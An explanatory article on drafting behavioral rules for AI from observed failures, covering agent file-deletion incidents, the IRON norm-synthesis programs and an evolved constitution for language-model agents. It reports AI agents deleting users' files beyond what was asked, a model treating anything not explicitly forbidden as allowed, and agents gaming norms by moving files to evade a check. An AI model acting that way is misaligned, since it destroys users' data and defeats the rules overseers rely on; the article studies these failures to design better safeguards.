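# Automatically proposing new behavioral rules for deployed AI from observed failures and conflicts

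## What it means to propose a rule from a failure

Automatic rule proposal methods use software to examine what went wrong with an AI system already in use and draft new rules for its behavior. The software may work from a log of harmful actions, a set of user complaints, or a record of two agents interfering with each other. Each rule is a sentence or a piece of code, and might require a vehicle to give way at a junction or an assistant to ask before it deletes a folder. Researchers did this for cars in simulated traffic in 2013. By 2025 and 2026, versions of the idea existed for AI agents, which are language models that can run commands, edit files and operate other programs.

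A failure shows that some rule was missing, but not which one. People have long faced this difficulty when writing rules after accidents, and systems that propose rules automatically face it too.

### One failure and three rules

On February 7, 2026, the venture capitalist Nick Davidov asked Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent that works on a user's own computer, to organize his wife's desktop. The request included deleting temporary Office files, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1441*. Davidov said the agent instead deleted a folder with about 15 years of family photos, which NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack* puts at more than 15,000. Landymore's *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to “Organize” Wife’s PC* reproduces the agent's explanation that its script had run `rm -rf`, a command that removes a folder and everything in it, on what the agent took to be a separate, empty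 folder. The command bypasses the Trash, so the photos could not be recovered from there. Apple's support staff eventually pointed Davidov to an iCloud feature that restored the files.

Suppose someone now wants a rule that would have prevented this. Here are three candidates:

- Never run `rm -rf` on a folder called "photos".
- Never touch the user's file system.
- Immediately before deleting a folder, list what is in it, and if it holds anything that the user did not ask to delete, stop and ask.

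Any of them would have saved the photos. The rule about "photos" is too narrow, since it would not protect a folder called "pictures". It also would not have prevented several similar accidents. On his weblog, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes a command in which a coding agent deleting three project folders ended the list with a stray `~/`, which stands for the user's entire home directory. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671* describes how an OpenAI agent on a cleanup task deleted most of the investor Matt Shumer's home directory in July 2026 after a helper agent filled in a variable wrongly. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes a third accident to the mishandling of junctions, which are links that make a folder stored elsewhere appear inside the current one.

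The ban on touching the file system is close to what Davidov advised others to do, which was to keep Cowork out of their actual files and away from anything hard to repair. The ban would prevent all of these accidents, but it would also stop Cowork from doing the job he wanted done, because organizing a desktop requires touching files.

A rule to list a folder's contents and ask before deleting it looks better. It would probably have caught the stray `~/` and the deletion of Shumer's home directory. It might not have caught the junction case, because a listing may show only the link and not the files it leads to. A programmer whose agent clears out generated files many times a day would also have to answer a question each time. The exact wording matters too. "Never delete a folder that still has files in it" could easily have failed on the Davidovs' computer, because the agent had already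 taken the folder to be empty and this wording wouldn't have required it to check.

A single incident shows only that the rule must cover that incident. How much more the rule should cover depends on what one thinks went wrong. The cause could be the command, the clash of folder names, the unchecked assumption, the vagueness of "organize" or the lack of a backup, and each suggests a different rule.

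### What a rule is and where it can live

A behavioral rule is an explicit statement of what an AI must, may or must not do in given circumstances. It can be a sentence in English or a few lines of code. Researchers on multi-agent systems, in which many software agents share one environment, call such a rule a "norm" and use "norm synthesis" to mean computing norms by algorithm instead of writing them by hand. Deontic logic, the branch of logic concerned with duty, sorts norms into obligations, permissions and prohibitions (Alcaraz, 2026, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*). In Alcaraz's notation, F(speeding) forbids speeding in general, while F(stop | on_road) forbids stopping only when the vehicle is on the road. The part after the bar is the context. Much of the difficulty in deriving rules from failures is in specifying this context, because an incident usually makes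 it clear what the agent should not have done that time, but much less clear when the same act would have been fine.

A rule can be put in a prompt or rule file, a guardrail, a specification, or training data, and this choice affects how strongly the rule constrains the AI.

Prompts are the least binding option. A rule file such as AGENTS.md, which a coding agent reads at the start of each session, works the same way. Both change what the model is likely to attempt, but not what the surrounding program allows. Anthropic makes this distinction in the documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code.

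A guardrail is a layer outside the model that allows or refuses an action before it takes effect. Claude Code users can write rules that deny a tool, require confirmation for it, or allow it. The program checks them in that order, so a denial always takes precedence. One of Anthropic's examples, `Bash(rm *)`, leaves the command line available but blocks calls that match the pattern. The rule applies regardless of what the model has read or concluded, but it matches only the text of a command, so it may miss a deletion inside a script that the agent runs under another name.

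A sandbox is a less precise guardrail. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report for one of its coding models, describes a sandbox that by default blocks the agent's network access and limits its edits to the current workspace. This protects everything outside the workspace but does little for a user who has given the agent the folder that contains the photos.

A specification, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, is a developer's written account of how its model should behave. It affects the model only through the work of the developer's staff, who can write training examples and tests to match it. A constitution is a list of natural-language rules that developers give to a model or train it to follow.

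Training data can teach a model a rule without stating it. OpenAI observed that its Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered edits a user had made during the task. It therefore trained GPT-5.3-Codex with a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for leaving those edits alone. The model keeps a habit learned this way in every session, but nobody can inspect the model to check what rule it learned. Alcaraz points out more generally that learning behavior from data or by trial and error copes well with complex environments but does not guarantee what exactly the system has learned.

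Wherever a rule is placed, its value depends heavily on how the model treats cases that no rule covers. Vaughan (2026), in *The Agentic Blast Radius*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol, the model in the Shumer case, tended to assume that "actions are allowed unless they are explicitly and unambiguously prohibited". Such a model treats every gap in a list of prohibitions as permission, so narrow rules are worth even less than they seem. Agents can also exploit exceptions. Alcaraz describes "norm avoidance", in which a learning agent games its norms. For instance, an agent that must ask before deleting anything outside a temporary folder might move files into one and then delete them without asking.

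### Incidents, complaints and conflicts

The evidence behind a proposed rule can be an incident, a complaint or correction, or a conflict. They support rather different conclusions.

An incident is an event in which the system did harm or nearly did. Incident records are concrete, but they often rest on little evidence. The entry on the Davidov case relies on one news report of the user's own account, and the database words it as an allegation. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) combines reports from multiple developers, which is better evidence that the problem was real. Neither kind of entry can show how often an agent does the same job without trouble. That requires a rate, and Vaughan cites one from OpenAI's simulations, where the rate of destructive behavior was 0.019% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.003% for its predecessor, GPT-5.5. The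 behavior remains rare, but its rate rose about sixfold. OpenAI also reported that GPT-5.6 went beyond the user's intent more often than GPT-5.5, at low absolute rates.

Complaints and corrections add the user's judgment of what the agent did. A user may object to an action, undo it, or replace it with the right version, even if it did no damage. Corrections can be more informative than incidents because they show what the person wanted instead. But they reflect only one person's wishes, and someone who has just lost 15 years of photos will ask for a stricter rule than someone whose agent has tidied the disk safely for months.

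A conflict may arise without anyone doing anything wrong. Two agents can each act sensibly and still collide, as when two vehicles enter a junction at once. In a rule conflict, two rules demand opposite decisions in the same case. For example, an agent cannot follow both "clear temporary files without bothering the user" and "ask before every deletion" when it deletes a temporary file. People can also disagree about whether an action was acceptable. Alcaraz treats such disagreement as normal and builds on Jiminy, an earlier design that weighs arguments from stakeholders such as the user, law enforcement and the manufacturer. A conflict is good evidence that the existing rules are incomplete, but it does little to show which side should give way.

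### From observation to retirement

Systems that propose rules are built quite differently, but the work falls into the same stages: observe, diagnose, draft, test, approve, enforce and retire. A system may automate some of these and leave the rest to people. Researchers on norms have long thought in similar terms. Savarimuthu, Ranathunga and Cranefield (2024), in *Harnessing the power of LLMs for normative reasoning in MASs*, refer to a life cycle in which a society creates, identifies, spreads and enforces a norm. Boer and Sileno, in *Anchoring Distributed Agency*, approach the subject from law and organizations, and list detecting failures, diagnosing them and revising procedures among the tasks AI could help institutions with.

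Observing means collecting the evidence, ideally as traces. A trace is the recorded sequence of an agent's actions, tool calls and observations in one session.

Traces matter most for diagnosis. Davidov received an explanation that the model generated after the event, which may not be accurate, but in the stray `~/` case Claude found the faulty command by reading the user's log. OpenAI diagnosed the July 2026 deletions by investigating a handful of reports. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, said the deletions usually happened when the agent had full access to the machine, with no sandbox and no automatic review. The agent would try to point `$HOME`, the variable that normally holds the location of the user's home directory, to a temporary directory, and then delete the home directory by mistake.

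Drafting turns the diagnosis into a rule, and even a diagnosis this specific left several options, of which OpenAI pursued more than one. Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* lists a change to the developer message (standing instructions from the company to the model), a push toward safer permission settings, and extra safeguards. Two second-hand summaries give more detail. Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models* includes among the measures an instruction not to reuse system variables, stricter automated checks on risky deletions, and further safety training. Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026) reports that Codex verifies the target of any deletion command before running it. If these summaries are right, one failure led to a narrow rule in the prompt, a much wider one in a guardrail,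 and new training.

The next step is testing. When OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex to respect users' edits, it also built a new evaluation to measure whether the training had worked. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) still has a section on accidental data-destructive actions. Such tests should run on a disposable machine because they can delete real data, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*.

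Approval is the decision to let the rule take effect. A person can make it, or the system can apply an evidence gate, which keeps a proposed rule inactive until enough observations support it. Enforcement then applies the rule through a prompt, a guardrail, a specification or the training data. Retirement removes a rule that is no longer needed or does harm, and it is easy to neglect. An instruction about `$HOME` may have little use once every deletion passes through a reliable check, but it still takes up room in the prompt and can conflict with later rules.

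### Scoring a rule

A rule against harmful actions can go wrong in two ways. A missed case is a harmful action that the rule lets through, and a false alarm is an acceptable action that it blocks or flags. Precision is the share of stopped actions that really were harmful. Recall is the share of harmful actions that the rule stopped. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

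This is the harmonic mean, which stays low if either number is low. The table applies it to the three rules from the Davidov case. The counts are invented and assume 200 attempted deletions, 20 of them harmful.

| Rule | Harmful, stopped | Missed cases | False alarms | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never delete "photos" | 1 | 19 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Never touch files | 20 | 0 | 180 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.18 |
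| List contents, then ask | 16 | 4 | 24 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.53 |

The narrow rule has perfect precision and the broad rule has perfect recall, so neither measure alone is enough to judge a rule. F1 combines them but weights missed cases and false alarms equally, even though most people would accept quite a few unnecessary questions to avoid losing a photo archive.

Precision also depends heavily on how rare the harm is. Suppose 19 of 100,000 tasks involve a harmful deletion, in line with the 0.019% rate for GPT-5.6 Sol. A guardrail that catches all 19 but also stops 1% of the harmless tasks would raise about 1,000 false alarms, so its precision would be under 2%. A test set in which a tenth of the cases are harmful, like the one in the table, can therefore make a rule look much more precise than it would be in use.

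The source of the test cases also matters. The rule about "photos" has a perfect score on the one incident that inspired it. A rule is overfitted if it fits the incidents it was derived from but does worse on new cases. The usual way to detect overfitting is a held-out test, which uses cases that played no part in producing the rule. For a rule drafted from the `$HOME` deletions, the stray `~/` and the Windows junctions would be reasonable held-out cases. A regression is a case that the system handled correctly before a rule change and handles wrongly afterward, such as when an agent that used to clear temporary files now refuses. Finding regressions requires keeping the old successes and running them again, so an archive that contains only failures can't be used to find them.

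Two questions remain for any system that drafts rules this way. The first is how to recognize a rule that fits only past failures, because the next accident may have a cause nobody has recorded. The second is who should approve a proposed rule. The user who suffered the loss, the company that runs the agent, and the other users who would have to answer the agent's extra questions could each claim a say, and they may well want different rules.

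## IRON: norms computed from traffic collisions and user complaints

A designer can try to work out every norm before the agents start to act, which researchers call design-time or off-line synthesis. The designer describes all the states the system can reach and marks the ones to avoid, and an algorithm searches for norms that keep the agents out of them. The search is computationally hard, but a more basic problem is that it needs a complete list of states, which nobody has for an open system. In the thesis *On-line norm synthesis for open Multi-Agent Systems*, Morales (2015) calls a system open if its population changes over time and its agents may come from third parties, so that nobody knows their behavior beforehand. Public roads and websites that anyone can join are open in this sense.

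Run-time, or on-line, synthesis produces norms while the system is operating. In most of this research the agents settle on norms among themselves, which works only if they are able and willing to take part. *Automated Synthesis of Normative Systems* (Morales, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues, 2013) introduced IRON (Intelligent Robust On-line Norm synthesis), a program that needs no such cooperation. It monitors the agents from outside and drafts a norm when something goes wrong. The agents only have to understand the norms, and they are free to disobey them.

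### From a collision to a norm

The main test case is a simulated junction of two roads on a grid of 19 by 19 cells. Each car follows a random route and moves one cell per time step, or tick. It perceives only three cells, one to its left, one in front and one to its right.

A norm in IRON pairs a context with an instruction. For instance, ⟨left(>), obl(stop)⟩ obliges a car to stop when the cell to its left holds a car heading right. The context has three cells, and each can take six values (a car facing one of four ways, nothing, or "anything"), so there are 6³ = 216 possible norms and 2²¹⁶ possible sets of them. IRON starts with no norms and uses collisions to guide its search instead of going through all these sets.

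Suppose cars A and B collide in the middle of the junction. A function written by the designer flags the new state as a conflict. IRON then compares it with the state one tick earlier, when A had B to its left, heading right, and nothing in its other two cells. It picks one of the two cars at random, say A, and looks up what A perceived and what A did, which was to go forward. The draft norm prohibits any car from going forward in that context:

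⟨{left(car heading right), front(nothing), right(nothing)}, prh(go)⟩

IRON activates the norm at once and sends it to all the cars. If it has handled a similar conflict before, it can adapt the earlier solution, a technique called case-based reasoning.

The drafting step assumes that the agents involved in a conflict caused it by what they did just before. In a longer journal article, *On-line Automated Synthesis of Compact Normative Systems*, Morales, López-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting norm may not be valid, so IRON has to keep evaluating it. IRON tests the norm on live traffic without first requiring human approval or a set amount of evidence.

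The guess is at least narrow, because the draft rule specifies what is in all three cells. BASE, an earlier program by the same group, could derive "stop when there is a car to your left" from one collision, and that rule applied whatever was in the other two cells. The journal article criticizes this as generalizing from scarce evidence. Banning an AI from touching files because it lost one photo folder would be the same kind of generalization.

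### Effectiveness and necessity

IRON gives each norm two scores. Effectiveness measures whether conflicts stop when agents comply, and necessity measures whether conflicts follow when they don't. Both come from four counts, taken at each tick over the cars to which the norm applied:

- C₀: cars complied and no collision followed
- C₁: cars complied and a collision followed
- V₀: cars violated the norm and no collision followed
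- V₁: cars violated the norm and a collision followed

Each count has a weight that the designer chooses. With the weights from the 2013 traffic experiments, the rewards for a norm are:

effectiveness reward = C₀ / (C₀ + 5 × C₁)

necessity reward = 2 × V₁ / (2 × V₁ + V₀)

A collision despite compliance therefore counts five times as much as a safe outcome, and a harmful violation counts twice as much as a harmless one. IRON then blends each reward into a running score:

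new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × reward

Here α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly new evidence replaces old. A separate parameter, β, does this for necessity.

In an invented example, with counts larger than a single tick would give, cars comply with the norm from the collision between A and B 20 times and collide in 1 of those cases. They violate it 10 times and collide in 8. The effectiveness reward is 19 / (19 + 5) = 0.79, and the necessity reward is 16 / (16 + 2) = 0.89. If both scores started at 0.5 and α and β are 0.1, they rise only to about 0.53 and 0.54, so the norm has to keep performing well to raise them much further.

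Without its weights, the necessity reward is the rule's precision, estimated from violations. IRON can estimate it only because some cars disobey. If every car complied, IRON couldn't tell a necessary norm from an unnecessary one. A guardrail that blocks every forbidden act also makes this estimate impossible, because nobody sees what the blocked acts would have done.

Keeping the two scores separate was an improvement on BASE, which combined them. In BASE, a norm that prevented every collision but was mostly unnecessary could look good overall.

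Neither score reflects how bad a conflict is. At the junction this hardly matters, because all collisions are alike. But suppose a norm requires an agent to list a folder's contents before deleting it, and one violation in 5,000 destroys something irreplaceable. The necessity reward over those violations is 2 / (2 + 4,999), or about 0.0004, and IRON would soon discard the norm.

### Generalizing, specializing and dropping norms

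IRON calculates the average and deviation of each score over a window (200 evaluations in the journal version). If the average plus the deviation falls below 0.2 for either score, IRON deactivates the norm. The inactive norm stays in a graph that records everything IRON has tried, so IRON can reactivate it later.

IRON can generalize norms that perform well. In an example from the journal article, it has separate norms for giving way to ambulances, police cars and fire engines coming from the left. It can replace them with a single norm about emergency vehicles, but only if all three exist and each has performed well. In the 2013 experiments, "well" meant that the average minus the deviation was at least 0.6 for both scores. IRON therefore requires evidence of performance for broad norms, but not for narrow drafts.

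Specialization reverses the process. If giving way to fire engines proves useless, the general norm's scores fall too. IRON then deactivates the general norm and restores the ones for ambulances and police cars.

With a low cutoff for dropping norms, IRON keeps any norm that avoids conflicts, even if those conflicts are rare. After trying various settings, Morales and colleagues advise a high cutoff only when the user wants a very compact set of norms and is willing to tolerate occasional conflicts.

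### What happened at the junction

The simulation was crowded on purpose. Three cars entered at every tick, and cars filled 41% to 48% of the cells. In a typical run from the 2013 paper, each car disobeyed the norms 30% of the time. The first collision came at tick 13 and produced the first norm. At tick 41 IRON made its first generalization, which cut the set from nine norms to eight. It drafted its last norm at tick 3,215 and made its last generalization at tick 3,349. By then it had tried 16 norms and 20 different sets, and it was left with these four:

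| A car must stop when it perceives | Effectiveness | Necessity |
|---|---|---|
| a car to its left, heading right | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| cars to its left and in front, both heading left | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| cars in front and to its right, both heading right | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| a car in front, heading the same way | 0.83 | 0.33 |

The norm about a car to the left is an ordinary priority rule, which IRON derived without any information about traffic law. The norm about a car in front requires cars to keep their distance. Its necessity is low because the car in front rarely stops, so violations are usually harmless. Morales and colleagues call it "preventive" and argue that cars should still follow it if the aim is to eliminate collisions. IRON might well have dropped this norm if the cutoff had been 0.4 instead of 0.2.

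None of the norms reached an effectiveness of 1, even though compliant cars no longer collided with each other. When several norms are involved in a collision, IRON cannot identify which one was at fault, so it lowers all their effectiveness scores.

The researchers ran 100 simulations at each rate of disobedience from 10% to 90%. They counted a run as converged if the norms stayed the same for 10,000 ticks and no new collisions occurred. In the 2013 paper, every run converged at rates up to 50%, and none did above 80%. The journal version, which used a slightly larger grid, reports full convergence only up to 40%. BASE converged much less often, in 72% of runs at a disobedience rate of 30% and in none above 40%.

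IRON can converge while cars are still crashing. According to the journal article, collisions that follow a norm violation do not count against convergence, since a norm already covers them. With 30% disobedience, cars still crashed. The experiments show that IRON can find norms that would prevent collisions if the cars obeyed, even when it learns from cars that often disobey.

Morales and colleagues also compared the four norms with traffic lights. Both prevented all collisions. A trip that would take 19 ticks on an empty road took 27.1 on average under the norms and 46.1 under the lights. But the simulated lights let only one of the four lanes go at a time, which makes them a rather weak baseline.

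### Fewer, simpler and more liberal norms

A set of norms can prevent every collision and still be needlessly long or strict. The same group tried to fix this in later programs.

*Minimality and Simplicity in the On-line Automated Synthesis of Normative Systems* (Morales, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues, 2014) presents SIMON, which aims for compact sets of norms. Minimality is the number of norms, and simplicity is the total number of conditions in them; lower is better for both. IRON has trouble producing compact sets because it generalizes cautiously. If no car collides with a fire engine, IRON never creates a norm about fire engines, so it never reaches the general norm about emergency vehicles. SIMON can generalize from two norms. Given good norms for ambulances and police cars, it adopts the norm for all emergency vehicles, then reverses the generalization if the fire engine case later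 performs badly.

In 200 simulations per program, with 30% disobedience, IRON ended with about 8.8 norms containing 18.3 conditions. The best version of SIMON ended with about 5.1 norms and 7.2 conditions. Its norms were similarly effective and scored slightly lower on necessity, but it took 14% longer to converge. SIMON produced the same set of norms in 141 of its 200 runs, while IRON produced 173 different sets. Much of IRON's output evidently depended on which collisions occurred in each run.

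However, a simpler version of SIMON performed worse when it could optimistically generalize all three conditions of a norm at once than when it could generalize only two. This was because it overgeneralized and then had trouble rebuilding a compact set of norms.

SIMON usually produced only five norms, but they stood for 18 specific constraints, and not all of those were needed. For example, if one norm requires a car to give way to the left and another requires a car to give way to the right, either norm alone prevents the collision. *Synthesising Liberal Normative Systems* (2015), by Morales, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues, describes LION, a system that looks for such redundancy. When a pair of norms applies to two cars at the same time, LION compares the results when both cars comply with the results when only one does. If the results are about the same after at least 20 observations of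 each kind, the norms are substitutable and LION drops one. If safety requires both cars to comply, the norms are complementary and LION tries to keep them together.

In another 200 simulations per program, LION's sets imposed 21% fewer specific constraints than SIMON's most common set, with no loss of effectiveness. LION's sets had about as many norms as SIMON's, but the norms had more conditions because exceptions make rules longer. LION also took 28% longer to converge. According to Morales, a later program, DESMON, lets the designer adjust how much information must accumulate before a norm enters the set.

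When LION drops one of two substitutable norms, it picks the one whose removal harms compactness least, but drivers might care more about who has to wait. Riad and Golpayegani (2021) raise this objection to IRON in *Run-time Norms Synthesis in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Systems*. IRON constrains one randomly chosen party to a collision, so traffic from one side may always have priority over traffic from the other. Drafting a norm for each party would be fairer, but then both cars might stop and neither could move. Their program drafts both norms and decides on each occasion which one to apply, using a utility function that is again chosen by the designer and can include the waiting time of other vehicles.

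### Complaints instead of collisions

IRON contains nothing specific to traffic, so researchers can apply it to another setting by replacing the conflict detector and the vocabulary of the norms. Morales, Mendizabal and colleagues first did this in *Applying IRON to a Virtual Community Scenario* (2013), a small demonstration in which eight ordinary users and two spammers shared a website. IRON ended up prohibiting the spammers from posting spam. Their later, fuller study, *Using IRON to Build Frictionless On-line Communities*, presents the method as a remedy for terms of service that owners write without consulting anyone and that moderators apply inconsistently.

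A conflict is now a post that draws too many complaints. IRON waits until a post has at least 10 views and then calculates:

complaint ratio = complaints / views

If the ratio exceeds a threshold, IRON drafts a norm against the person who uploaded the post. The article gives the threshold as 0.3 in its list of parameters and as 0.5 in the text. A typical norm is:

⟨{user(u1), section(Multimedia), category(spam)}, prh(upload)⟩

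This norm forbids user 1 to upload spam to the multimedia section. If user 1 has also drawn complaints in the forum and the news section, IRON can merge the three norms into one that covers the whole site. It does not generalize from user 1 to other users, so the result is closer to a list of bans than to a rule about spam, and no norm restricts a new spammer until users complain.

In the user-complaint case, IRON scores norms only on necessity. It leaves out effectiveness because, when a spammer posts nothing, there is no way to tell whether the norm worked or the spammer had nothing to post that day. In the necessity score, a harmless violation counts twice as much as a harmful one, the reverse of the traffic weights.

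The simulated users are very simple. Every post comes from a database that labels it as correct, spam, porn, insult or violent, and the label is always right. In the main experiments, "moderate" users post only correct content and never complain about it, but they complain about spam with a fixed probability called the complaint rate. Spammers post only spam, never complain, and disobey norms at random 30%, 50% or 70% of the time. No user opens a second account.

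With 10 users and 100 simulations per setting, the results were:

| Moderates and spammers | Where convergence was partial | Where every run converged | Norms tried | Norms at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 3 | 23–71% of runs at a complaint rate of 25% | from 50% | 12 | 3 |
| 5 and 5 | 78–86% of runs at 38% | above 42% | 20 | 5 |
| 3 and 7 | 8–11% of runs at 58% | from 65% | 28 | 7 |

The ranges reflect disobedience, which helped this time. Spammers who ignored the norms drew more complaints and gave IRON more to work with.

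The three populations have more similar expected complaint ratios for spam than the table suggests. If everyone views posts equally often, this ratio is the share of moderates times their complaint rate, which is 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.18 for the first population, 0.5 × 0.38 = 0.19 for the second and 0.3 × 0.58 = 0.17 for the third. Norms therefore start to appear at nearly the same expected ratio in all three, well below either version of the threshold. This is probably because 10 views are a small sample. With an expected ratio of 0.18, a post has about a 9% chance of collecting four or more complaints in its first 10 views, which puts it over 0.3. Among many posts, some will exceed the threshold by chance, and one is enough to trigger a norm.

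### A majority against a harmless minority

The simulated moderates never object to acceptable posts, so the experiments could not show what happens when complaints are unfair. The formulas allow a rough calculation of the effect.

Suppose three of the 10 users post in a minority language. The posts harm no one, but the other seven users dislike them and complain 80% of the time. The expected complaint ratio is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, which is above both 0.3 and 0.5, so IRON drafts norms against the three users, as it did against the three spammers.

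Taken literally, those norms would be worse than intended. IRON's vocabulary has no category for "unpopular", so the posts would have to count as correct. Each norm would therefore prohibit its target from uploading correct content to that section but still allow the same person to upload spam.

Evaluation would not reveal the mistake. Suppose the three users defy the norms with 10 more posts, and nine of these exceed the threshold. The necessity reward is 9 / (9 + 2 × 1) = 0.82, above the 0.6 needed for generalization, so IRON would extend the bans to the whole site. If the three users comply instead, there are no violations and the necessity score does not change. The norms could then outlast the hostility that produced them, because IRON would get new evidence only if someone broke a norm.

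Seven people complaining about three spammers produce the same numbers as seven people complaining about three speakers of another language, so changing the threshold can't separate the two cases. The complainers also don't need to be a majority. In the experiments, three moderates who complained about 65% of the spam they viewed were enough to get norms against all seven spammers. That is welcome when the posts are spam, but three persistent users with a grudge could do the same to seven others.

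A complaint ratio measures how many viewers object, but IRON cannot judge whether the objection is a good reason for a rule. The ratio therefore supports a weaker claim than Morales's description of the method as creating norms when enough users agree that they are needed.

### What the designer has to supply

IRON drafts norms without human help once a designer has listed the possible actions and the terms that can describe a context. The list of terms has to stay short, because the number of possible norms grows exponentially with the number of conditions. In the traffic simulation, three cells with six values were manageable. A coding agent can write any command, so it has no comparable list of possible actions.

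The designer also supplies the conflict detector. Collisions are easy to recognize and complaint ratios are easy to compute, but the minority example shows how much the choice of detector matters. Every later step, from drafting norms to retiring them, uses the detector's output without checking it.

Morales and colleagues also require that a conflict result from an action in the previous tick, that it involve the agent that caused it, and that only a few agents take part. Many failures of AI agents don't meet these conditions. In the `$HOME` deletions, for example, a program that looks back one step would find the command that erased the files but miss the earlier attempt to change the variable.

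All the evidence comes from simulations, and each program was tested only in the traffic junction or 10-person website where it had learned. Experiments with human users were still being planned when the online-community study was published. IRON also needs conflicts to happen before it can draft norms, and violations to happen before it can find out which norms matter. This is harmless in a simulation but could hurt people in a real deployment.

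## Rules evolved in a simulated society of language-model agents

IRON could only combine terms its designer had listed. A language model removes that limit because it can write rules in ordinary English, but someone still has to decide which rules are good. In *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026) had a language model write whole constitutions and kept the ones that scored best in a simulated society.

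Earlier work also evolved norms. In *Synthesising Evolutionarily Stable Normative Systems* (Morales, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2017), norms spread among simulated cars according to how much they benefited the cars that adopted them. Kumar and colleagues instead use one score for the whole society, so they can select a constitution even if some agents do badly under it.

### Six agents and an Overseer

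Six agents share a 6-by-6 grid for 40 turns. All run on GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Three agents need 150 units of wood to build a shelter, and the other three need 120 units of stone and 30 gems to build a market. Each agent sees only its own cell and the ones around it.

An agent takes one action per turn. It can move, gather a resource, deposit it in its team's project, give it to another agent, send a message or rest. It can also attack another agent, which kills the target 25% of the time, or try to steal, which works 40% of the time.

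Every 10 turns the simulation's "Overseer" eliminates the agent that has deposited the least. Four of the six agents are therefore gone by the end, however well they all behave. Since only an agent's rank matters, robbing a rival can be as useful as working harder. Kumar and colleagues created this pressure on purpose, and they score each run as follows:

stability = 0.5 × productivity + 0.3 × survival − 0.2 × conflict

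Productivity is the average progress of the two projects. Survival is the share of agents alive at the end. Conflict is the number of attacks and thefts divided by 10, capped at 1. Negative totals count as zero. With two survivors at most, the best possible score is 0.5 + 0.3 × 2/6 = 0.6.

The evolved constitution was compared with three others. "Zero-Sum" tells agents to sabotage the other team, hoard resources and put their own survival first. "HHH", based on principles published by Anthropic, tells them to be helpful, harmless and honest. The third, which Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus wrote in a single attempt, tells them to contribute, cooperate with their team, avoid unnecessary harm, compete honorably and adapt.

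### How the search works

The search starts from the Zero-Sum constitution and maintains three separate populations, called islands, of 10 constitutions each. In each iteration, the program does the following on every island:

1. It picks a parent constitution, usually one with a high score.
2. It gives GPT-OSS-120B the parent's text, score, productivity and conflict rate, and asks for an improved version.
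3. It runs two simulations with the new constitution in every agent's prompt and averages the scores.
4. It files constitutions by score and number of rules, and keeps the new one if its slot is empty or holds a lower-scoring constitution.

Every five iterations, the program copies the best 20% of each island to the next island. A full search takes 30 iterations and about 180 simulations, and costs $50 to $100 in fees.

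The same model, with the same weights, plays the agents under every constitution, and only the text in its prompt changes. The evolved constitution therefore constrains the agents no more strongly than a rule file would.

In the best search, the score rose from 0 to 0.104 in the first iteration, when the fighting stopped. It reached 0.517 at iteration 18 and peaked at 0.577 at iteration 23, with a new top-priority rule, "Deposit First": "If carrying any resource your team needs, use DEPOSIT_RESOURCES immediately." Six more rules follow in order of priority. They include heading for whatever the team lacks most, broadcasting only after finding a cell with at least two units of a needed resource, and not attacking or stealing unless another agent has attacked that turn, because "Minimizing conflict protects score."

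Three searches with a single island went less well, ending at 0.255, 0.364 and 0.536. The worst got stuck on constitutions under which agents spent most of their turns sending messages.

### What the 123% consists of

Kumar and colleagues report 10 runs for each constitution:

| Constitution | Stability | Productivity | Survival | Conflict | Social actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-Sum | 0.000 | 26% | 0% | 100% | 10.2% |
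| HHH | 0.249 | 30% | 33% | 0% | 62.2% |
| Written by Claude | 0.332 | 51% | 33% | 9% | 54.7% |
| Evolved | 0.556 | 91% | 33% | 0% | 0.9% |

The evolved constitution scored 123% higher than HHH. Survival and conflict were the same under both, so the whole difference came from productivity. Social actions (messages and gifts) fell by 98.6%.

According to the paper, the silence arises because agents with the same precise rules can predict each other and have little need to talk. A simpler explanation is that sending a message uses up an agent's turn. For example, one HHH agent carrying wood that its team needed reasoned from "Be Honest" that it should share information, so it broadcast its find instead of depositing the wood.

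Kumar and colleagues also conclude that concrete rules work better than general principles. This is plausible, but the experiment changed several things at once. The evolved constitution is more concrete than HHH, but it also has more than twice as many rules, explains how the Overseer works, and came out of about 180 simulations of the same game. Claude had one attempt and no feedback. According to the paper, Claude knew the objective, but the printed prompt describes the game without giving the score. The search prompt includes questions about whether the rules are specific enough and whether agents are wasting turns, which favors concrete rules and fewer messages. A fairer comparison would include concrete rules written by a person who had watched a few runs.

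Some of the paper's numbers are also inconsistent. The 10 runs for the evolved constitution include the two from the search that selected it. Those two averaged 0.577, so the range of all 10 can't be 0.550 to 0.570, as the paper reports. The productivity figure of 91% also conflicts with the simulation's published rules. An agent gathers one unit per turn, and eliminations leave the six agents only 180 turns in total, but 91% of the 300 units is 273, so the simulation must have worked differently from its description.

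The paper defines success as finishing both projects with at least one survivor on each team. The score does not include this test, and no run passed it, since a stability of 0.570 means a productivity of 94%, which is short of finishing both projects.

### Raising the score by harming agents

Kumar and colleagues link the survival term to the philosopher John Rawls's concern for the worst-off. But the Overseer eliminates one agent at every review, and the score is the same whichever agent it eliminates.

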